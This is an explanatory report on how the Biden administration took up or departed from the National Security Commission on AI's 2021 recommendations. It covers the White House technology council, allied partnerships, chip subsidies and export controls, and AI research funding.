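# The Biden administration's response to the National Security Commission on AI report

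## What the commission asked for and how the White House first answered

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent federal body that advised the President and Congress on AI and national security from 2019 until October 2021. Its 15 members submitted their final report on 1 March 2021, less than six weeks after Joe Biden became President, so they had prepared its more than 100 recommendations almost entirely under Donald Trump. Biden's officials shared the commission's view of China and took up most of its broad aims, but they differed from it on two questions of organization. Biden did not create the White House technology council that the commission wanted, and his administration made many separate agreements with allies instead of forming the single coalition the commission had proposed.

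### The commission and its working method

Congress created the commission in Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, that year's version of the annual defense policy law, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The act required a report within six months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), but the work took two years.

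Lawmakers nominated 12 of the commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies: Andy Jassy at Amazon, Safra Catz at Oracle, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. Others came from government, research institutes and investment firms. The charter allowed for a staff of 26 and about $5 million a year, and federal agencies lent more people, according to Yll Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director*.

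The commission gave advice throughout its work. The *Preface* to its final report lists a first report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memorandums and several papers on COVID-19. In the *First Quarter Recommendations* of March 2020, the commissioners argued that holding ideas back for another year would not serve the national interest.

That decision matters to Biden's response because Congress wrote a batch of the early recommendations into the NDAA for 2021, leaving his officials to carry out provisions they had not chosen. Trump vetoed the bill, and the Senate completed the override on 1 January 2021, 19 days before Biden took office. One provision made the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office at the time, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, as the commission had asked. The law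 also required a new National AI Initiative Office in the White House and a task force to plan a shared pool of computing power for researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021).

### What the final report contained

The final report is 756 pages long and has two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff in government, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers White House strategy, talent, research, intellectual property, chips, technology protection, alliances and related technologies. Most of the 16 chapters have a Blueprint for Action, an annex that lists actions for particular departments or committees. The commission also drafted laws and executive orders so that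 a willing President or committee chair would have text to start from.

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. NSCAI's strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, is more measured. It places the United States ahead on most indexes, with the gap closing quickly, and gives China "a reasonable chance" of taking the lead in the coming decade. It recommends "targeted disentanglement" in sectors critical to security rather than cutting all ties, along with a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology.

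The commission's main deadline was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Schmidt, Work and colleagues' *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), which four commissioners gave to the House of Representatives on 12 March, divides the Pentagon's share of this goal into two parts. By 2025 the department was to have the foundations in place: common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software and data, and faster ways of buying and budgeting. It was also to reach "military AI readiness" by then, with new concepts for fighting, performance goals and a design for a joint network. The commissioners left the Pentagon to define those performance goals, which makes it hard to say whether the department met the deadline.

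For the country as a whole the commission proposed a National Technology Strategy on four pillars:

- winning the competition for AI talent
- promoting American AI innovation
- protecting American advantages in AI
- leading a favorable international order for AI

### Objections to the commission

Critics attacked the commission for its membership, its omissions and its secrecy. Jassy, Catz, Horvitz and Moore worked for companies that compete for Pentagon contracts. Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019 and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Wired that the commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose legislation could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the commission's proposals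 could have that effect. One would have the Pentagon build an AI platform on services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and another would push the whole department toward commercial AI products for its paperwork.

Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry, and that the group had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign partners. Schmidt's spokesperson said that Schmidt was appointed for his expertise and had filed the required ethics forms, which Pentagon lawyers reviewed. When Wired asked the technology companies about conflicts of interest, Oracle did not respond and the others largely ignored the question. The possible conflicts do not make the recommendations wrong, and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, praised the commission's report as a concrete strategic plan. But they are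 a reason to want evidence from outside the commission before accepting its own account of its success.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, welcomed the proposals for risk assessments, an independent auditor and stronger oversight in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), but complained that the commission offered Congress no substantive limits on the use of AI. The commission had instead asked for a task force to recommend legal restrictions later. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021), a critic named Davisson described this as deferring a critical question. The commissioners held that public trust depends on lawful use, and that the government should earn it through audits, transparency and a right of redress. These measures would provide real oversight, but they would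 leave almost every use of AI permissible until somebody else set limits.

EPIC had already sued the commission in September 2019, after it refused EPIC's requests for records and for information about meetings. A federal court in Washington ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that the commission also had to open its meetings under the law on federal advisory committees. The commission named transparency as one of its two guiding principles and later pointed to a good record, with five public sessions that included about 15 hours of live-streamed deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. After the June 2020 ruling, however, open meetings were a legal duty that the commission had resisted, and the ethics forms EPIC obtained had the details blacked out.

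### Measuring adoption

A recommendation counts as adopted if a later law, order or program matches it in substance, partly adopted if only some of it was carried out, exceeded if the government went further than the commission proposed, and not adopted if nothing comparable followed. Whether the government acted because of the commission's recommendation is a separate question.

It is harder to establish that the commission deserves credit for a measure. Timing can rule this out, since a measure that came before a recommendation cannot have resulted from it. The best evidence for it is an official or lawmaker who names the commission as the source. For example, a House committee accepted 11 amendments to the NDAA for 2022 from Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik that, by Langevin's account in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National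 Security*, implemented the commission's recommendations. This establishes where the amendments came from but not that they became law, because a committee vote is an early step.

Published tallies of the commission's success mostly concern the NDAA for 2021, and they disagree:

| Who counted | Figure for the 2021 NDAA |
|---|---|
| Langevin, at the March 2021 hearing | 13 provisions, from the first-quarter recommendations only |
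| Luke James, technology journalist | 17 recommendations |
| The commission and its former spokesperson | 19, or "over 19" |

In the hearing record, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), Langevin gave the lowest number, but it covers only one set of proposals, so the total could be higher. *The 2021 National Defense Authorization Act Zeroes In on AI Development* (James, 2021) gives 17 without a list. The commission's own figure of 19 is plausible, but nobody can confirm it by counting the AI sections of the law. Stanford HAI's summary covers 20 of those sections, which only partly overlap with the commission's 19. For example, the commission counted tests of recruits' computational thinking, which are not among Stanford's 20. More than one group also claims credit for some of the shared sections, with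 Stanford HAI claiming a leading role in shaping the provision on research computing.

The Batch newsletter's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) gives a much larger number, stating that "over 190 laws" enshrined the commission's recommendations in 2021 alone, and cites Wired. But the Wired article gives 19, as does The Batch itself a few lines later, citing the commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler. ExecutiveGov (2021) had reported the commission's claim as "over 19" recommendations, so the 190 is most likely 19 with a stray zero and can be disregarded.

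A figure of about 20 percent implemented by December 2024 also circulates online, without any list of the recommendations it counts. Bajraktari gave no number when he later told the Senate that Congress had passed "many of our legislative recommendations". A proper audit is possible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, publishes one every year for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cyber security. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) rated about 35 percent of that commission's 82 original recommendations as fully implemented, down from 48 percent a year earlier, so a count from one year may be out of date by the next.

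### The July 2021 summit and the two sets of pillars

After March the commission turned to promoting its proposals. Defense Daily reported that Bajraktari expected about six months of work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to carry them out. The most visible result was the Global Emerging Technology Summit, which the commission hosted on 13 July 2021. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin spoke, as did officials from NATO, Japan and the European Union. Austin announced plans for spending on military AI.

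Sullivan's speech, which the White House published, was the administration's first full answer on strategy to the commission. He described a first wave of the digital revolution that seemed to favor democracy, a second in which authoritarian governments struck back, and a third that democracies still had to bring about. He also named four elements of American policy. In September 2022 he presented a revised list, in remarks the White House also published, at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt had founded this private organization four days after the commission expired, with Bajraktari as chief executive.

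| Commission, March 2021 | Sullivan, July 2021 | Sullivan, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the talent competition | Included under investment | Nurture top STEM talent |
| Promote AI innovation | Invest in enduring advantages | Invest in the science and technology ecosystem |
| Protect U.S. advantages | Protect the technological ecosystem | Protect technology advantages |
| Lead a favorable international order | Set the rules of the road with allies | Deepen and integrate alliances |
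| No separate pillar for values | Promote shared values | No separate pillar for values |

Sullivan's 2022 list matches the commission's more closely than his 2021 list does, because it gave talent in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) its own pillar and dropped the one on values. Although the two strategies agree in content, there is little evidence that Sullivan took his framework from the commission. Nearly any American technology strategy would include something about money, people, protection and allies. In 2021 Sullivan cited "the report" only on the need for talent, and in 2022 he traced the pillars to the vision he had laid out the year before.

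The administration's own priorities are clearer where it differed from the commission. Sullivan told the 2021 summit that national security required competition among companies, and he praised a new executive order that promised closer scrutiny of mergers and rules on the accumulation of data. None of the commission's four pillars includes antitrust, and the commission members he was addressing included serving executives of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

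The gap is narrower on privacy. The commission's chapter on privacy and civil liberties dealt mainly with limits on the government's own use of AI. Sullivan treated privacy as part of the technology competition, through investment in machine learning that protects personal data and new reviews of foreign software.

Clean energy was Sullivan's largest addition to the commission's priorities. In 2022 he ranked it with computing and biotechnology as one of the three families of technology that mattered most, and counted the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate law, among the administration's investments in technology. The commission's list of key technologies had included energy storage, but nothing on that scale. Sullivan did not mention the commission's proposal for a standing technology dialogue with China in either speech.

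### The council that Biden did not create

The commission's main proposal for the White House was a Technology Competitiveness Council. It reasoned that the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy each handled part of technology policy, and that nobody below the President and Vice President could settle disputes between them. A rule on chip exports, for instance, may help security but hurt the companies that pay for the next generation of chips. The Vice President would chair the new council, and a new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would run it day to day.

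The commission included a draft executive order in the Blueprint for Action titled *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. The draft named 16 members of the council, most of them from the cabinet and the White House staff, and required the council to write a National Technology Strategy within a year and annually after that. The council would also work with the White House budget office to align agency budgets with the strategy.

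Biden did not issue the order. He already had a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, a post that Sullivan told the summit was the first of its kind and had existed "from day one". The administration took office on 20 January 2021, nearly six weeks before the final report, so the report could not have prompted the post's creation. The commissioners wanted the new council in addition to the post. Their draft order mentions the deputy adviser by title, as the person through whom the council would coordinate with the National Security Council.

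A deputy adviser does a different job from the proposed Technology Competitiveness Council, because the adviser works inside the security staff and cannot arbitrate between that staff and the economic staff. The job also combined emerging technology with cyber security, and when Sullivan described it in July 2021, he turned immediately to an executive order on cyber security, the protection of industrial control systems and ransomware. The National AI Initiative Office covered another part of the council's proposed role, but it coordinated AI research and was created by the law of January 2021. The council therefore counts as not adopted, although the White House gave technology a higher rank than before.

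The commission had a personal link to Biden's staff. Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, took a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, listed him as a witness before a House committee in June 2023, by which time he was president of the research organization RAND. His White House post makes it more plausible that the commission's ideas reached the people drafting policy, but it does not tie any single decision to the final report.

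### One coalition or many partnerships

The commission wanted the United States to lead an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies. Members would coordinate investment, defend technical standards from political pressure and resist the misuse of technology by authoritarian states. The commission also wanted a Multilateral AI Research Institute alongside the coalition, and a State Department reorganized for technology diplomacy.

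By July 2021 the administration had instead announced a Trade and Technology Council with the European Union, a science and technology partnership with Britain, and agreements with Japan and South Korea. It had also started a working group in the Quad, which joins the United States with Japan, India and Australia. Sullivan admitted to the summit that these efforts did not fit in "a single neat forum". He defended the "modular approach" as more flexible and more likely to produce results, and said that many allies preferred it. Blinken likewise said the goal was "strong networks — plural" (Peterson, 2021, *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*).

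Not everyone at the summit agreed. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, called for a multilateral technology alliance that would put standards first, C4ISRNET reported, and NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoana, asked partners to work together "without duplication". Sullivan's small groups could start sooner because they didn't have to wait for every democracy to agree on a charter, but their work overlapped. The Quad group and the council with the European Union both had technical standards on their agendas, and by 2022 both had added 5G. Someone in Washington had to keep the groups' work consistent, which was part of the job the commission had meant for its Technology Competitiveness Council.

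By September 2022, Sullivan's list of partnerships had grown to include Israel, India, the G7 and the AUKUS security pact with Australia and Britain, and he said the administration was now "connecting the dots" in an integrated strategy. Much of the cooperation the commission wanted took place, but without the coalition that was supposed to organize it, so the recommendation was partly adopted. The commission's claim to credit is weak here too, because the Quad group began in March 2021, the same month as the final report, and Sullivan did not name the commission as the source of any of the partnerships.

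The commission fared better with the State Department. Rigler said the department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns, although government auditors found it had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with another agency's similar work. Blinken told the summit that he had asked his two deputies how to "elevate and institutionalize" technology expertise across the department.

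## Chip subsidies and export controls

The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. It proposed subsidies for American production and export controls on the machines China needed to catch up. The Biden administration pursued both. It went much further on exports than the commission had advised by restricting AI chips themselves, but it never fully cut off China's access to one of the two types of machine the commission had singled out.

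### The two-generation goal

Chipmakers measure progress in "nodes", named in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A smaller node means smaller transistors, the switches that do a chip's computing, so more fit on a chip and the same work takes less power. The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) noted in an October 2025 report that the nanometer figure is only a rough guide to a chip's sophistication. The committee put the best logic chips of that time at 3 nanometers, with hundreds of billions of transistors each. Each step down the series of nodes is a generation. In recent years the series has run from 16 or 14 nanometers (which the industry treats as one generation) to 10, 7, 5 and 3.

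In 2019 the leading manufacturers worked at 7 nanometers, and SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was starting production at 14. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) also puts China two generations behind that year. McGuire worked on technology controls at the commission, the State Department and the White House before giving this testimony to a House subcommittee. By his figures, the commission was asking the United States to keep a lead that already existed. That lead was only partly American, since Intel is American but the other two leading manufacturers, Samsung and TSMC, are South Korean and Taiwanese. The commission wanted more of the most advanced production to take place in the United States.

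### Subsidies

Chapter 13 of the final report called for a refundable tax credit for investment in chipmaking, which a company would receive in full even if it owed less tax than the credit was worth. The commission also wanted money to develop and build equipment in the United States for making chips at 3 nanometers and smaller. It asked for a national microelectronics strategy within 270 days.

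Congress granted most of this in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52 billion for the chip industry, mainly $39 billion in factory grants and $13 billion for research, plus a 25 percent investment tax credit, according to the industry association SIA (2024). A month later, Sullivan said in remarks the White House published that the $52 billion exceeded the real cost of the Manhattan Project. He also pointed to guardrails that stop recipients from making investments in China that harm American security.

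The main chip subsidies the commission proposed therefore count as adopted, but it deserves little credit for the idea. The *CHIPS for America Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2020, already contained a tax credit for chip investment. Congress then authorized the grant programs in the NDAA for 2021, two months before the final report. That law did not fund the programs, so the commission was joining a campaign to fund them. The strategy came late, when the National Science and Technology Council published its *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024) three years after the final report.

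The tax credit outlasted the Biden administration. It originally ran to the end of 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2024), and the 2025 tax law raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025, according to iFactory's vendor guide *CHIPS Act Incentives 2026*. Oxman (2026) told a House committee that China plans to invest $142 billion in its chip industry, $67 billion more than all the support under the CHIPS and Science Act. Subsidies alone were unlikely to preserve the U.S. lead against spending on that scale.

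### What the commission advised on exports

The commission thought that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, because algorithms are widely available, and that hardware was a better target. But the *Blueprint for Action* for chapter 14 warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably do substantial damage to the American chip industry and could weaken the country's overall position. The commission wanted narrow controls on chokepoints, meaning products that only the United States and a few close allies make.

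Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, were the main chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the only kind that the commission considered able to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometers. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, the next most advanced, use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology. Their more sophisticated models can make chips below 16 nanometers.

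The commission asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of presumptive denial for both types of machine, under which each government would refuse export licenses for China unless it had a special reason to grant one. The policy would also cover specialized parts such as EUV light sources and mirrors. The Commerce and State Departments would assess how well existing controls had worked, and could then consider controls on other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching.

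The commission proposed letting American companies continue to sell AI chips to China under end-use controls. A company that sold high-end chips there would certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and would report its sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. The commission conceded that these controls would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology, but favored them because they could keep American companies from contributing to such abuses and would hardly slow sales.

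*Technology Protection*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's summary of the chapter, says export controls should also slow a competitor's efforts to build its own industry in sensitive technologies. The Trump administration had already begun to use them that way. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China, and in December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to buy certain American goods. The commission noted that the Netherlands had not said whether it would approve future EUV sales, and wanted a standing rule.

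### Sullivan's larger lead and the October 2022 rules

In remarks published by the White House, Sullivan said on 16 September 2022 that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He rejected the idea of staying only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors.

Sullivan was abandoning a "sliding scale" policy much older than the commission. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the policy to a 2002 government review. The policy let China buy better machines as the world's best manufacturers advanced, but always some years behind them. Sullivan wanted the limit on China to stay where it was while everybody else advanced.

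The commission's proposal was closer to Sullivan's position than its goal of a two-generation lead suggests. Leading manufacturers had reached 5 nanometers by 2021, three generations beyond 16, so a successful ban on machines for making chips at 16 nanometers and below would have given them a lead of more than two generations.

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chipmaking tools and the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers.

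| The commission's advice, March 2021 | What the government did by January 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stay two generations ahead in chips | Sought as large a lead as possible | Exceeded |
| Deny China EUV machines | Kept the Dutch block of 2019 in place | Adopted |
| Deny China ArF immersion machines | Won allied limits on newer models, with older ones still on sale to most of China | Partly adopted |
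| Align Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones | Reached agreement in 2023, with large gaps | Partly adopted |
| Assess results, then consider other tools | Restricted many more tools, parts and repairs | Exceeded |
| Keep selling AI chips, with certificates and quarterly reports | Required licenses for the most powerful chips | Exceeded |

The controls on AI chips departed furthest from the commission's advice. The restrictions of 2022 and 2023 covered chips above a performance threshold but not ordinary processors, so they were somewhat narrower than what the commission had warned against. The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to it because the rule would have applied worldwide. The rule also included controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The commission had argued against controlling algorithms because they are widely available, but that objection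 has less force for weights a company keeps secret.

McGuire describes several layers of American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department blocked exports of a set of advanced tools to all of China, and of every American tool, however old, to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It stopped Americans from servicing equipment in those factories and put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to cut off their supply of parts. For logic chips, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nanometers and below, the same threshold the commission had used.

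That match is weak evidence of influence. The commission took its account of which machine makes which chip from a January 2021 study by Saif Khan at Georgetown University, which officials could have read directly. McGuire, who had worked for the commission and so had reason to credit it, instead writes that Biden's officials decided to expand Trump's equipment controls after seeing what they had achieved. Sullivan gave another reason in his speech, saying that the sanctions on Russia earlier in 2022 had convinced him that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as prevent sales.

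### The gaps between allied rules

American controls on lithography depend on other governments, because only Dutch and Japanese companies make the DUV machines that China needs for advanced chips. Both governments agreed in 2023 to restrict some equipment, but they still permit the sale of certain DUV machines to China. Unlike the United States, they have not banned all tool sales to advanced factories, and they largely allow their companies to service equipment there. According to McGuire, China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's technicians.

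In December 2024 the Biden administration extended its equipment controls to foreign-made tools that contain American parts or any chip made with American technology, which in practice covers every tool. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but kept asking those two to tighten their own rules. The commission had hoped that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would align their controls by agreement. Biden's officials kept to that approach with the Dutch and Japanese, whose cooperation mattered most, but had not fully succeeded four years after the commission's final report.

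The commission had also asked for enough staff and technical expertise to run the controls. In late 2025, both McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP were still asking Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

### Investment screening

The government moved more cautiously on investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks, but in 2021 disclosing minority stakes in AI or chip companies to it was mostly voluntary. The commission wanted Congress to make disclosure compulsory for investors from China, Russia and several other countries. In an order on 15 September 2022, Biden instead told CFIUS which risks to weigh, such as a deal's effect on American technological leadership. Sullivan called the order the first formal presidential guidance in the committee's history, but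 it did not change who had to file, so the recommendation was at most partly adopted. In August 2023 Biden also ordered limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, which the commission's *Blueprint for Action* had not proposed.

### Results of the controls

The policy had worked by late 2025, judged by the commission's measure. McGuire wrote that China was three generations behind the leading chip manufacturers, up from two in 2019, and still could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometers at scale. China's best AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one. That share would fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027 if Huawei and Nvidia kept to their published plans.

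China was still advancing, though. It moved from 14 to 7 nanometers in those years, about two generations, while the leaders moved three. It also bought equipment at a remarkable rate:

- China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the companies' revenue.
- It bought 90 of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024, by McGuire's figures, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.
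- ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue between 2022 and 2024 from Chinese customers that American companies could not freely supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half.

The figure for immersion machines is the most awkward one for the Biden administration, because the commission had named that type of machine in 2021. Some of the buying was stockpiling. CSIS cites executives at toolmakers who said in 2024 that Chinese customers had built up inventories and were struggling to absorb what they had bought. But a stockpile makes future controls less effective, and the yearly updates to the American rules gave Chinese companies a reason to build one.

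The commission's fear for American companies proved partly right, at least for chip toolmakers. According to CSIS figures, which include an estimate for 2024, the three largest American toolmakers increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. But they shipped more and more of those goods from factories abroad. Their sales to China were 1.6 times the value of American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. According to industry sources, much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods exported from the United States.

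### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

Critics argue that export controls defeat their own purpose, because Chinese factories that cannot count on American machines will help Chinese toolmakers improve, while American companies lose money they would have spent on research. Some evidence supports this. After Washington cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, the memory chipmaker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its production, even though no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time.

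Allen replies in the CSIS paper that China had settled on this goal long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial plan already set targets for domestic chipmaking tools, including an immersion lithography machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States imposed no controls. Research spending by the largest Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before the 2022 rules and somewhat more slowly afterward, the opposite of what one would expect if the critics were right. Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools, but points out that they also cut its toolmakers off from American parts and advice.

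The reply makes a stronger case about China's motives than about the results. Allen says the data cannot show why spending growth slowed, and stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain it. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese toolmakers raised their share of their home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, and most of that period came before the 2022 rules. They remained weakest in lithography. By October 2025 China had not produced a commercially viable immersion machine, so the commission had at least chosen a good chokepoint.

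### The controls after Biden

Trump kept most of the structure but changed the policy on AI chips. In May 2025 his administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In December he said Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Selling powerful chips under conditions is closer to the commission's advice than Biden's restrictions were, although the commission wanted human rights protections and did not suggest a fee.

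Congress, by contrast, sought tighter controls. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* reports that two House committee chairmen asked for stricter limits on equipment in February 2026, as China appeared to be making some of the breakthroughs that the controls were meant to prevent. A bill of 2 April would tighten equipment controls and align Dutch and Japanese controls with them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). The commission had asked for the same alignment five years earlier. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) records that later in April a House committee approved a bill that would require the State Department to report on whether the chip controls work. The commission had wanted a similar assessment before the government widened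 its equipment controls.

Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centers in other countries, a gap that the commission's plan did not address. The latest change, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, closes this gap by requiring a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

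Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American rules use for AI chips. That is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100s, a small number for a modern data center. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on, but it exempts many American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

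## Research money, immigration and government hiring

Congress funded most of the chip program the commission wanted but did much less for AI researchers. Federal research spending fell far short of the commission's targets, and Congress rejected every version of the commission's plan to give green cards (permanent residence) to foreign scientists. Biden's officials did much of what existing law allowed on visas and hiring, though Donald Trump has since reversed some of it.

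### The path to $32 billion

The commission wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The 2026 figure would have come close to federal spending on biomedical research, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. Most of the money would have gone to existing science agencies and a new technology foundation.

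The baseline for civil AI research funding is uncertain. Research Professional News put it at about $1 billion a year in 2021. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, from the federal program that coordinates computing research, shows a request of $1.5 billion for that year, made up of $912 million for AI programs and $590.5 million for AI work inside other programs. The commission's first target of $2 billion appears to be double the $1 billion figure, so it would be easy to meet if NITRD's broader count were used.

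Later official totals are harder to use because they include Pentagon programs. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas* notes that unclassified defense programs were added to the reports with the fiscal 2023 edition. The table below uses NITRD's wider count and leaves out the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA. The 2022 figure is an estimate that assumes defense made up the same share of the $2.9 billion total as it did a year later.

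| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defense AI research | Share of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | About $2.3 billion | About 115% |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | 62% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (Trump's request) | 7% |

The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The 2026 figure is a request, and Congress decides the final amount. NITRD warns that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests, so the real cut may be smaller than the apparent one of a third. Agencies also revise their numbers heavily. NITRD earlier put non-defense spending for 2024 at about $2.3 billion, $0.8 billion less than it later reported. A revision of that size would not bring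 spending close to $32 billion, so the recommendation was not adopted.

CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* also gives $3.3 billion for non-defense research in 2025, but that figure was probably the total request for the year, including defense. If so, it matches NITRD's later estimate only by coincidence.

The commission set a separate target for the Pentagon of $8 billion a year in AI research spending by 2025, AIP reported. NITRD's estimate for that year is about $0.85 billion, but excludes classified work.

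In May 2024 a bipartisan working group of four senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy that adopted the commission's $32 billion figure. It set a goal of spending at least that much each year on non-defense AI "as soon as possible" and named the commission as the source. Few of the commission's ideas have such a clear record of influence, but the roadmap was not a spending bill. Two years earlier, the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized large increases in science funding, but an authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and later budgets did not provide most of it. According to the Atlantic Council, federal AI research funding has leveled off despite that law.

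Private companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024. CSIS argues that the government should still spend more because companies concentrate on products and underinvest in early research whose benefits spread to everyone, such as work on privacy or on how AI models reach their answers. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024) adds that China is raising public research spending and subsidizing computing power. These are good reasons for a larger budget, but they don't show that $32 billion is the right amount or that universities and agencies could have used a budget that doubled every year.

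### A shared computer for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was meant to give academics the computing power and data that large companies already have. The commission wanted the government to build it, and Congress had already ordered a task force to plan it in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021.

The task force began work in June 2021 and published its final report in January 2023. Its plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years and needed further action by Congress, HPCwire reported. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) argued that unequal access to computing narrows the range of people and ideas in AI research and contributes to bias in AI systems. Biden's officials made the same argument, along with one about competitiveness, in the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). The project therefore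 now had a social purpose as well as the strategic one the commission had stressed.

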